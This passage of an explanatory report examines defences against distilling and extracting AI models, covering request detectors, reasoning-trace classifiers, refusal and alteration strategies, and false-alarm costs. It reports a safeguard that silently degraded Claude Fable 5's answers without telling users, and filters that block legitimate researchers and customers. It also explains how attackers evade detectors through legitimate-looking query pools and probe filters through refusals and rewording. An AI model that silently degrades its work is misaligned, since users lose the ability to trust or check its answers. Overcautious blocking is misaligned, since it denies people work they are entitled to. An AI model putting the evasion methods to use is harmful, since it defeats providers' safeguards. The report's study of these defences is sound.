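| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If attack traffic makes up a fraction ρ of the window and a fraction c of the reference sample, the expected score is proportional to (ρ − c)², so it rises with the difference between the two fractions, whichever is larger. With 5% contamination in the reference sample, a window with 5% attack traffic looks normal and a clean window looks suspicious. A provider that learns about a campaign only after months of traffic could realistically face contamination on that scale. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

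The low false-alarm rate also calls for some caution, because it comes from only about 2,100 windows, of which about six were flagged, and each legitimate window came from the same source as its reference sample. In a real service, customers bring new projects, and school terms and product launches change what people ask. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate traffic may drift and recommend regular recalibration, but recalibrating on recent traffic would also let a slow attacker's requests into the reference sample.

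### The same detectors on other attacks

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, tested MMD, PRADA and SEAT on attacks that get their requests in different ways. It calibrated each detector on legitimate batches, then ran it on new legitimate batches and attack batches of the same size.

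MMD and SEAT recognised the traffic from QEDKS, an attack that expands a few seed questions using templates and follow-ups. SeqKD, a much simpler attack, takes its requests from a fixed pool and trains the copy on the answers. The pool combined real chatbot conversations with questions from 11 public collections on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. The detectors could hardly distinguish SeqKD's requests from legitimate traffic. In their summary, Liu, Zhao and colleagues do not report that PRADA recognised either attack.

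The original test of MMD included QEDKS among its four attacks, so the new success confirms an earlier result. The failure involves a kind of attack that the original test left out. The attackers in that test drew on different sources from the legitimate users, which is the kind of difference MMD is designed to detect.

An attacker would lose little by choosing the less visible method. The table shows how well copies performed after 1,000 requests to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. Accuracy is an average over six standard tests. Similarity compares the wording and meaning of the copy's answers with the target's. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated texts score about 0.

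| Attack | Source of requests | Accuracy | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Fixed pool | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Fixed pool | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| LoRD | Fixed pool | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Fixed pool | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| Model Leeching | Templates applied to the pool | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Seeds, templates and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |

SeqKD's copy was slightly more accurate than QEDKS's and nearly as similar to the target. SODA, LoRD and GAD send requests from the same pool as SeqKD and differ only in how they train on the answers, so they should be as hard as SeqKD to detect from requests alone. The detection tests used a different target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but there is no obvious reason for that to change the comparison much.

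The Model Leeching attack keeps only the short answer extracted from each response. Its copy was as accurate as SeqKD's but sounded far less like the target. Short answers therefore seem to be enough for an attacker who wants accuracy, but not for one who wants fidelity.

Collecting more answers did not reliably improve the copies either. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues raised the number of requests from 100 to 10,000, accuracy hardly changed for SeqKD, rose slightly for SODA, and fell for Model Leeching and QEDKS. All the copies started from a smaller Llama model that could already follow instructions, which probably left them less to learn. A filter that cut such an attacker's answers from 10,000 to 100 might have little effect on the copy's test scores.

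A distiller can also obtain a model's outputs without sending it requests. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. The provider receives only the real customers' own requests, so a request filter cannot block this method.

### Filters on requests for protected reasoning

The filters that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in most detail try only to recognise requests for the hidden reasoning trace. They therefore don't need to judge how much a model trained to copy the original would learn from an ordinary answer.

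Anthropic described its two-stage filter on 12 October 2026. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic trained the classifiers to recognise both direct and indirect attempts to obtain a model's full reasoning. Internal and external testers then looked for ways around the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. In a typical two-stage design, a fast classifier screens every request and a slower, more accurate one checks those that the first flags. If the first flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second confirmed 4% of those, the filter would block 0.08% of legitimate requests, and only 2% would need the slower check. Anthropic claims a false-alarm rate below 0.1% and now charges for some blocked requests.

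Anthropic uses the classifier alongside limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, and bans and usage caps for persistent abusers. It says distillers now extract 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The figure covers all these measures together, so it does not show the effect of the classifier alone.

It is also Anthropic's own count on its own platform, and no independent auditor has checked it. The count presumably includes only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so a switch to a method it doesn't detect would look like a reduction. KultureGeek adds that the fall does not prove distillers have given up, since they may have moved to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the defences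 will hold.

OpenAI's safeguards, announced with its GPT-6.2 models in November, act at several points in a request. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning while still explaining its answers to people who ask for ordinary reasons. One set of classifiers checks requests for extraction attempts, and another checks outputs for leaked reasoning, including in data the model passes to other tools. A separate system looks for coordinated campaigns, using signals from requests and accounts.

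OpenAI tested these safeguards with automated attacks run by six different models, which adjusted their attempts according to how the target responded. It reports the average success rate for two kinds of attack:

| What the attacker sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

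If these rates applied to each attempt independently, an attacker seeking earlier reasoning would have needed about two attempts per success before and would need about 500 now. For current reasoning, the number would rise from about four to 111. The test used attackers that adapt, which is a stronger check than replaying a fixed list of known attacks. But both the model and the safeguards changed between the two columns, so the classifiers may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and its six attacker models may not have tried what a determined human team would.

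Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are not directly comparable because Anthropic measured how much reasoning real distillers obtained, while OpenAI measured how often simulated attacks succeeded. Neither figure measures the effect on the quality of a copied model, which also depends on what the attacker can learn from visible answers.

Distillers may mostly collect visible answers. About four fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February belonged to the campaign it attributed to MiniMax, and it listed coding and tool use as that campaign's targets. Customers receive finished code and tool calls as part of the service. A filter that protects hidden reasoning therefore allows a request for a difficult program, whoever sends it, unless the request also asks for the reasoning trace.

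## Choosing what happens to a query that scores high

A provider must decide how to respond when a query's score exceeds the threshold. Refusal is the obvious choice, but there are several others. The options differ in how much an attacker still learns and how much a legitimate user loses to a false alarm.

| Response | What the attacker still gets | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
|---|---|---|
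| Refuse | No answer, but the knowledge that the query scored above the threshold | The whole answer |
| Return only the label | The predicted class, which is often enough for a good copy | The probabilities, and so any way to tell a close call from a clear one |
| Alter the answer | A distorted answer, from which a prepared attacker may recover much of the original | Accurate probabilities and, with some defences, the right label, often without warning |
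| Answer with a weaker model | Usable training data of lower quality | The difference in quality between the two models |
| Slow or charge the user | The full answer, later or at a higher price | Time or money |
| Suspend the account | Everything collected so far, and the option of opening another account | The whole service, including answers to harmless queries |

Slowing or charging users does the least damage when the score is wrong, and proof of work is one way to slow them. Suspending an account does the most damage, so it needs evidence about the whole account, not just one query. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *ModelGuard* that any response based on how much each account has learned fails against attackers who split their queries among several accounts.

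### A refusal is also an answer

The classifier returns "no" below a secret switching point of 0.3 and "yes" above it. Suppose the provider refuses every query within 0.04 of that point. An attacker who queries 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 gets "yes", "no", "yes" and a refusal. The lower edge of the refused zone must lie between 0.25 and 0.3125, and the upper edge between 0.3125 and 0.375. Six more queries for each edge narrow each gap to 1/1,024.

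In general, if the provider refuses everything within δ of the switching point t, the edges of the zone are

a = t − δ and b = t + δ, so t = (a + b) / 2.

The attacker in the example needed 16 queries to locate the switching point to one part in 1,024, compared with ten without the filter. An attacker who knows δ needs to find only one edge, because t = a + δ, and so needs only ten queries again. The attacker can now label every input in the zone, even though the provider refused every query there. Refusals can also speed up a search, because with three possible replies the attacker can learn up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits from one query instead of one bit.

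The calculation is less exact if the zone extends further on one side of the boundary than the other, but the attacker still learns that the boundary lies inside the zone. With many features, the attacker has to repeat the search along many lines. If the filter scores how unusual a query looks, a refusal reveals little about the target's boundary but helps the attacker learn how to get past the filter.

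The provider can make the zone's edges harder to find by randomising its refusals, for example by refusing 90% of the queries inside the zone and 10% of those outside. A single refusal then no longer proves that a query was in the zone. But an attacker who sends three nearly identical queries and goes by the majority will judge correctly 97% of the time, so the search takes about three times as many queries. The provider also refuses one in ten ordinary queries and answers one in ten of the queries it meant to block. BDPL's randomised labels have the same weakness.

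Delaying replies slows searches in which each query depends on the previous answer. If the service held all its replies until the end of the day, the ten-step search would take ten days. The attacker could adapt by sending 32 evenly spaced queries on the first day and 32 more inside the remaining gap on the second. Those 64 queries would narrow the gap to 1/1,089 in two days. Ordinary customers would wait until the evening for every answer. Delaying only the flagged queries would spare most of them, but the attacker could then tell which queries were flagged as easily as from a refusal.

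A provider can also answer normally and postpone the penalty, for example by closing suspicious accounts once a week. The attacker can't easily tell which query crossed the threshold, but keeps up to a week of correct answers.

### ModelGuard and the limits of altered answers

A provider can alter an answer without telling the user that it flagged the query. However, an attacker who knows how the provider alters answers can try to recover the originals. ModelGuard, a defense for classifiers that return a probability for each class, is designed to resist such attacks.

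Write y for the target's true probabilities, ŷ for the ones the customer receives, and ỹ for the attacker's reconstruction of y. The provider chooses ŷ to

maximise L(ỹ, y)

subject to Σ |ŷ_k − y_k| ≤ ε, summed over the classes k,

where L measures how far the reconstruction is from the truth. Two other conditions apply: the likeliest class must stay the same, and ŷ must be a valid set of probabilities that add up to 1.

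These conditions limit the harm to users. The label never changes, and ε caps the total change to the probabilities. The cap is still loose at ε = 1, the value used in the main tests, because it lets the provider move up to half of the total probability between classes. For an image that the target rates 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", the provider could return 51% and 49%. The customer would get the right label but wouldn't know that the target had given it a probability of 90%.

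The provider cannot solve this problem directly because it doesn't know how the attacker will reconstruct the answers. Tang and colleagues offer two versions of ModelGuard. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker uses the altered answers without trying to recover the originals, so that ỹ = ŷ. With one further approximation, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

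ModelGuard-S assumes that the attacker makes the best possible reconstruction, which is the average of all the true answers that could have produced the altered one. For N queries and C classes, Tang and colleagues derive a floor under the error of any reconstruction:

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp( (2 / NC) · h(Y | Ŷ) ).

Capital letters stand for all N answers together, and h is the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the true answers after seeing the altered ones. The provider raises the lower bound by returning the same altered answer for many different true ones.

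ModelGuard-S keeps an ordered list of replies for each class. When the target model produces an answer, the defence sends the customer the first reply on that class's list whose total difference from the answer is at most ε. If no reply is close enough, the defence adds the target model's answer to the end of the list and returns it unchanged.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the first "cat" image produces (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which goes on the list. A second image produces (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The two answers differ by a total of 0.56, so the second goes on the list too. A third image produces (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), which is slightly closer to the second answer than to the first, but the customer gets the first answer because it comes earlier on the list.

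The order matters because inconsistent replies leak information, much as refusals do. If the defence always chose the closest reply, the third image would get the first reply when sent early and the second when sent again later. From that change, the attacker could infer that the true answer lies near the dividing line between the two. Tang and colleagues sent the same 50,000 images twice to a closest-reply version, and between 393 and 2,443 replies changed, depending on the classifier. For those images, averaging the two replies reduced the reconstruction error by 31% to 46%. Too few replies changed to affect the copies much, but the ordered list removes the leak.

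In the main experiments, Tang and colleagues attacked four image classifiers. Some attacks trained a copy directly on the replies or on the labels alone. The strongest usually built a table of true answers and their altered versions, then used it to recover the true answers from the replies. The figures below show the accuracy of the best copy from any attack. "Unusual queries altered" refers to Adaptive Misinformation, an earlier defence that returns wrong answers only to queries that look out-of-distribution.

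| Image collection | No defence | Unusual queries altered | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 83.0% | 82.8% | 80.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 71.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 65.6% | 62.5% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 87.1% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

Adaptive Misinformation is the closest of these defenses to a filter on high-scoring queries, and it gave almost no protection. When an attacker trained directly on its replies, the accuracy of the copied bird classifier fell from 71% to 52%, but an attacker who first estimated the model's original outputs from those replies recovered the whole loss. The defense also lowered the target model's accuracy for users by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

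Testing a defence only against a naive attacker can be misleading. Under ModelGuard-W, a copy of the bird classifier trained directly on the replies was only 32% accurate, by far the lowest accuracy under any defence. Accuracy rose to 68% when the attacker worked backwards from the replies to estimate the model's original outputs.

ModelGuard-S protected the model much better, but so did returning only hard labels, which beat ModelGuard-S on the birds and came within 1.5 points of it elsewhere. The main advantage of ModelGuard-S is that customers still get approximate probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could still use the highest probability to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With ε at 0.75 or below, the familiar image got the higher value in at least 80% of random pairs. With hard labels the figure is 50%, because every answer looks equally certain.

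On CIFAR-10, none of the defences reduced the best copy's accuracy by more than 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues explain that with only ten classes, the labels alone are enough to copy the model. Any response that preserves the label has the same limit.

The working-backwards attack had an advantage over a real attacker because its table was built around the true answers. On the other hand, Tang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run it with a complete table. ModelGuard alters the answers to every query, not just those that score high, so it has no false alarms in the usual sense, but all customers get distorted probabilities. Tang and colleagues did not test a version that distorts only the answers to suspicious queries.

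### Claude Fable 5 and the choice between visible and silent responses

A provider also has to decide whether to tell users that it has changed their answer. Anthropic took both approaches when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which quotes the launch post, Anthropic said it would send requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and would tell users each time. Anthropic already sold access to Opus 4.8, so the fallback gave distillers nothing they couldn't already buy.

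Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives some idea of how much performance users lose to fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts and scored 84.3%. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the extra safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. These figures reflect all of Fable 5's safeguards, not just the one for distillation.

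A separate safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one across many machines. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original description of the safeguard, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user. The methods included rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but this estimate doesn't measure how often the safeguard would be wrong.

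After strong protests, Anthropic announced late on 10 June that it would make this safeguard visible too, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The system card's 11 June changelog includes the switch to an Opus model.

Some press reports confused the two safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose this. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* also describes users being passed to a weaker system without notice. According to the original system card, the silent safeguard did not switch models, and requests flagged for distillation visibly fell back to another model from the start. The card disclosed the silent safeguard, but only on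 page 13 of more than 300.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had originally chosen invisible safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company said, and making them robust takes time. It said invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

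The technical part of the argument is sound, for the same reason that a refusal helps the attacker with the one-dimensional classifier. If the fallback is visible, an attacker can see whether each wording passed and keep rewording a request until it does. To stop this, the provider also has to block similar wordings, some of which legitimate users send. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it reversed course, telling Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

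Weakening answers without telling the user doesn't stop probing altogether. An attacker can request programs, run them against a set of tests, and compare the results across accounts or with those for similar requests on other subjects. A company training a rival model has the money and staff to do this, but a student who asks one question about training code probably doesn't, and may mistake a weakened answer for the best the model can do.

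The critics mainly objected that a silent rule undermines trust. According to Understanding AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically ...". If the rule is silent, even users it never affects can't be sure that an answer is the model's best. Others worried that academics couldn't benchmark the model, since a low score might reflect a hidden intervention. Engadget reports that researchers were concerned they had paid for a model that didn't do what they expected.

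Disclosure also lets users report mistakes. When a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the visible downgrade made the error obvious, and the question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. There is no evidence that his complaint led to the correction, but he would not have known about the downgrade if the safeguard had been silent. Willison welcomed the move to visible safeguards but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

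For extraction, telling users that their query was flagged seems better than silently giving them a worse answer. Worse answers can leave a distiller paying for poor training data, but mostly only until the distiller starts checking it. Meanwhile, a wrongly flagged user may act on a bad answer without ever finding out.

Visible safeguards leave Anthropic with the problem of probing. The company's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, says that distillation and frontier-model requests both visibly switch to another model in its apps. On the API, according to the system card, a blocked request returns the category of the refusal, which tells an attacker more than a plain refusal would. The help page also suggests that users edit a flagged message and try again, which is what someone probing the filter would do. Anthropic charges for some blocked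 requests, which makes probing more expensive.

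## What false alarms cost legitimate users

Even a filter with a very low false-alarm rate can block more legitimate requests than extraction requests, because legitimate requests are much more common. For example, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are extraction attempts. A filter that catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests would block 900 extraction requests and 999 legitimate ones.

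In general, if a share π of requests is extraction, and the filter has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, both per request, then

share of blocks that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table keeps d at 90% and f at 0.1% and changes only how common extraction is.

| Extraction share of requests | Extraction requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
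|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The provider wrongly blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests in every row, but it stops only a hundredth as much extraction in the last row as in the first. Because extraction is so rare in the last row, catching every extraction request would raise the share of correct blocks only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

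Outsiders can't tell which row of the table describes a real service. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to three campaigns in February without giving its total traffic. Those exchanges would be about 1% of traffic if the total were 1.6 billion exchanges, or 0.01% if it were 160 billion. The attackers' share also changes over time. If a filter works so well that most attackers leave, the service moves down the table, and the filter goes from blocking mainly attackers to blocking mainly customers.

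### Why blocks fall on the same users

If each request has an independent 0.1% risk of being wrongly blocked, a user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong block. Most affected users would be wrongly blocked only once or twice.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a user's requests resemble one another. A company may put the same instructions at the top of every request, and if those instructions trigger one false alarm, they will probably trigger more. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks one in ten requests from ten of the 1,000 users and none from the other 990. The total is still 1,000 wrong blocks and the false-alarm rate per request is still 0.1%, but the service is now unreliable for those ten users.

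The way Anthropic's filters work makes this kind of repetition more likely. Anthropic explains on its help page for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 that the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, connected services and the model's memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a block with text somebody else wrote. If the flagged message stays in the conversation, it can trigger the filter again when the user switches back to the original model.

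Concentrated errors also make legitimate users look like attackers. A provider that suspended accounts after five flags would mistakenly suspend about four of the 1,000 users if errors were independent, but all ten of the affected users if errors were concentrated. With 100 flags each, those ten would look like certain attackers to anyone who assumed independence, because a user with a 0.1% risk per request would practically never get that many. Anthropic bans persistent abusers or caps their usage, which requires distinguishing such customers from people who keep probing the filter.

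### Errors and correct flags

Some false alarms occur when the filter scores an uninformative query as informative. Others occur when it correctly scores a legitimate user's query as informative. A more accurate score prevents only the first kind.

With a boundary score, the provider builds these correct flags into the rule. If 5% of legitimate queries fall in the blocked zone, the filter blocks 5% of legitimate queries however accurate the score is. More generally, write u for the share of legitimate queries that are in the zone, s for the share of those that the filter flags, and e for the share of the rest that it flags by mistake. The false-alarm rate per query is then

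f = us + (1 − u)e.

Suppose 5% of legitimate queries fall in the zone near the decision boundary, and the filter blocks 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It then blocks 4.95% of legitimate queries overall. A perfect score would block 5%, because the filter would stop blocking queries outside the zone but would block every query inside it. Only a smaller zone would reduce the total much, and that would also let an attacker get closer to the boundary.

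With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the earlier service with 1,000 extraction requests in a million would block 49,950 legitimate requests and 900 extraction requests, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be extraction requests.

These may also be the cases where a user most needs an answer. A service that answers only easy questions may be of little use to a doctor or a lender, even if it answers 95% of their queries.

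Users arguably lose little when a filter refuses queries near the decision boundary, because the model's answers are least reliable there. If a two-class model is well calibrated, it is right with probability (1 + margin)/2, so a filter that refuses queries with margins below 0.1 withholds labels that are right at most 55% of the time.

The reply holds best for two-class labels. With more classes, an uncertain answer can still narrow the choice. If a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, a doctor learns that the third is unlikely and can order a test to separate the other two. Even with two classes, a user who knows that a case is close can ask for a second opinion. A provider could preserve this information by explaining why it refused the query, but the explanation that helps the doctor most, that the case lies near the boundary, is also what an attacker wants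 to know.

Filters on requests for a language model's hidden reasoning should flag fewer legitimate customers, since most can do their work without the exact trace. But a customer who has to justify decisions to a regulator might ask for every step behind an answer, and a filter could classify that as an attempt to extract the trace.

### Who is most likely to be hit

Auditors send some of the same queries as attackers. An auditor checking whether a lending model treats applicants fairly may change one detail of an application at a time and look for the point where the answer flips. The efficient way to find the smallest rise in income that would turn a refusal into an approval is to repeatedly halve the range of incomes being searched. An attacker would do the same, so no score based on queries alone could tell the two apart. Software testers also look for sudden changes in a model's answers,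 and benchmark runs can look like the collection of training data.

Customers with unusual data are at risk of false alarms from detectors that compare traffic with the training set, as were the accounts that sent HODA similar images from another source. Ordinary business use of language models can also look suspicious when it is repetitive and high-volume, because Anthropic associates such traffic with distillation. For example, a company might use one template to sort a million customer complaints. The company's traffic would not be coordinated across hundreds of accounts, so a provider that judged a single account without checking for such coordination would be more likely to make a mistake.

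Some users face extra checks before they send any request. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks are a smaller burden than a suspension, but they fall on people who may have little money or time to deal with them.

Some of the proxy services that resell access to a model mix distillation traffic with unrelated requests, so closing a proxy's accounts also cuts off customers who weren't copying the model. Some of these customers may be breaking the provider's rules on access, and others may not know how the reseller gets its service. For the false-alarm rate, those who only wanted answers are legitimate users, although a provider may not count them that way.

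Researchers have complained less about the distillation filter than about a separate one, which covers requests for help with developing frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post written while that safeguard was still hidden, argues that the line between such development and other AI research is extremely blurry. It adds that Anthropic's earlier filters tended to flag too much, so researchers could reasonably expect the new one to catch more than its description says. This is a prediction from past experience, not a measurement. A distillation filter must also separate extraction from legitimate research, because training one model on another's outputs is a standard research method.

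### Unequal effects on groups

Some services refuse low-confidence queries to help their users rather than to prevent copying, so that a doctor or an official decides the doubtful cases. Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification, and studies of it provide the best evidence of how a margin-based filter might affect different groups.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold. For a two-class model they define confidence as

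c(x) = ½ ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability of the predicted class. This equals zero when p is 0.5 and rises with the margin, which in a two-class model is 2p − 1. A threshold on one is therefore a threshold on the other. If the filter refuses everything with c below 0.1, for example, it refuses everything with a margin below about 0.1.

The tests used five data sets, covering hair colour in photographs, toxic comments, pictures of birds, chest X-rays, and whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier work had shown that models rely on a shortcut in each. The clearest case is chest X-rays, where the task is to recognise pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a tube. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss the fluid in patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

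Declining the doubtful cases raised average accuracy on all five data sets, but it helped much less for the group on which the model had been least accurate. On the sentence task, answering only the more confident half of cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for that group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more cases. Results on the other three data sets were mixed.

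Accuracy could fall, for example, if a hypothetical X-ray model relied on tubes visible in the image and a filter blocked the queries where the model's margin was small.

| | Larger group | Patients with fluid but no tube |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Right answers with no filter | 900 (90%) | 40 (40%) |
| Cases the filter refuses | 100 (50 right, 50 wrong) | 30 (18 right, 12 wrong) |
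| Right answers among those given | 850 of 900 (94%) | 22 of 70 (31%) |

In the smaller group, the model makes high-confidence errors on many patients because it predicts no fluid when the tube is missing. Its confidence is lowest for patients whose fluid it partly detects. The filter removes these low-confidence answers, more than half of which were right, and leaves the errors in place.

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for confidences that follow a regular, symmetrical distribution such as a bell curve (counting confidence as negative where the answer is wrong). Refusing doubtful cases then raises a group's accuracy if the model was already right about that group more than half the time, and lowers it if the model was mostly wrong. They also found that the real classifiers did clearly worse on the worst group than a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right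 and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random.

Their main results concern how accurate each group's answers are, not how often each group gets no answer. A filter could widen either gap. In the example, the smaller group gets refusals three times as often as the larger one, but a group about which the model is confidently wrong could also get fewer refusals than average and more wrong answers. If the provider used BDPL at its main setting, customers would get nearly random labels in place of refusals, and the layer would flip about 5% of the larger group's labels and 14% of the smaller group's.

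These results come from data sets chosen because models were known to treat some groups badly, so the effect may be weaker on other data sets. They also apply only to defences that use the margin or a similar measure. Still, a provider has good reason to check the false alarm rate for each group before turning on such a defence.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the target model with a method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. Declining doubtful cases then improved accuracy for every group. But the method requires a group label for each training example, and many providers lack that information. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a later survey, repeats both the finding and the remedy. It also notes that a model's accuracy on each group when it answers every case strongly indicates how large the gaps between groups will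 become. A provider can therefore check for likely problems before it has a filter to test.

### Anthropic's figure of 0.1%

Anthropic announced the best-known false-alarm rate from a working distillation filter with *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The Straits Times quotes it as "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%". Anthropic also described the filter as roughly as robust as the ones that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

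The press reports do not say what the 0.1% is a share of. "False positive rate" normally means the share of legitimate cases that a test flags, and the cases here are presumably requests. In the hypothetical service with 1,000 extraction requests in a million, a 0.1% rate would then mean up to 999 wrong blocks. If the figure were instead the share of blocks that are wrong, there would be about one wrong block. A rate per account could be far higher or lower than the rate per request, depending on how the errors are spread across accounts.

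The figure also depends on how Anthropic decides which requests were legitimate. If it ran the classifier on traffic from well-known business customers, the result might not hold for students or independent researchers. If it relied on complaints, it would miss users who gave up without complaining. Clubic reports that Anthropic accepts that the filter may reject some legitimate requests.

### Paying for a blocked request

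When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* said customers would not pay for tokens in most cases where a blocked request fell back to a weaker model. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic began charging on 24 September for some requests that its filters block before the model has written anything, in cases where Anthropic puts the filter's error rate below 0.1%.

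Anthropic lists the categories on its help page. It charges for refusals made before an answer begins if they come from the biology, distillation or frontier-model filters, which it says have its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Early refusals in other categories are free. If any filter stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced. Customers who have turned on automatic switching also pay for the weaker model's answer, but receive a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into that model.

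Charging for blocked requests adds little to a typical customer's bill. A customer with one wrong block in 1,000 requests pays for one useless request, while an attacker whose attempts fail 90% of the time pays for ten requests to get one success. This is a sensible way to make probing expensive without charging everyone more, as long as no customer gets a large share of wrong blocks. A customer who is wrongly blocked on one request in ten pays for all of those refusals, and may pay again for each fallback answer. The charge is largest for requests with long inputs, such as whole documents. Anthropic could keep the deterrent and refund the charge when a review finds that the block was a mistake.

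### Changes that developers had to make

Some of the cost comes from rules that apply even to users no classifier has flagged. Anthropic explains on another help page that people running distillation campaigns often alter the earlier turns of a conversation to get the model to reveal its earlier thinking. According to KultureGeek, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier context when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models, which have weaker protections, can't read reasoning traces that newer ones produced. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

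Developers may alter a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long history to save money, removing a customer's personal details, or handing the second half of a job to a cheaper model. If their program changes protected parts of the history, it can now get an error message. The developer can avoid the error by telling the service to drop the affected reasoning. The request then goes through, but the model loses that earlier reasoning and may write more to make up for it. Anthropic warns that this "can significantly increase output tokens" and recommends it only until the developer has updated the program.

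Clubic reports that several developers had to modify their software. The 0.1% figure probably does not include this disruption, because a program that breaks a rule about editing gets an error without any classifier judging it suspicious. For the developer, that error differs little from being wrongly blocked by a classifier. A provider that reports only classifier errors may therefore understate how much its defences disrupt legitimate users, even if the number is accurate.

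### Revenue turned away

Anthropic has also described losing revenue itself. The Tribune reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. Anthropic gave no dollar figure in these accounts. At an illustrative average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would be worth $5 million.

Distillers are paying customers, so giving up their revenue makes it more believable that Anthropic wants to stop distillation. The total lost revenue covers traffic that Anthropic judged malicious, including any legitimate traffic it misjudged. It does not measure the harm to legitimate users or the money lost when they leave.

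Mistakes are most serious when the provider closes an account. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Asianet Newsable's report on OpenAI's weekly action against accounts doesn't include a false-alarm rate. If a provider acted against 10,000 accounts a week and 99% of those decisions were correct, 100 legitimate users a week would still lose some or all of their access. Quick bans limit how much an attacker collects, but they leave little time to check the evidence by hand.

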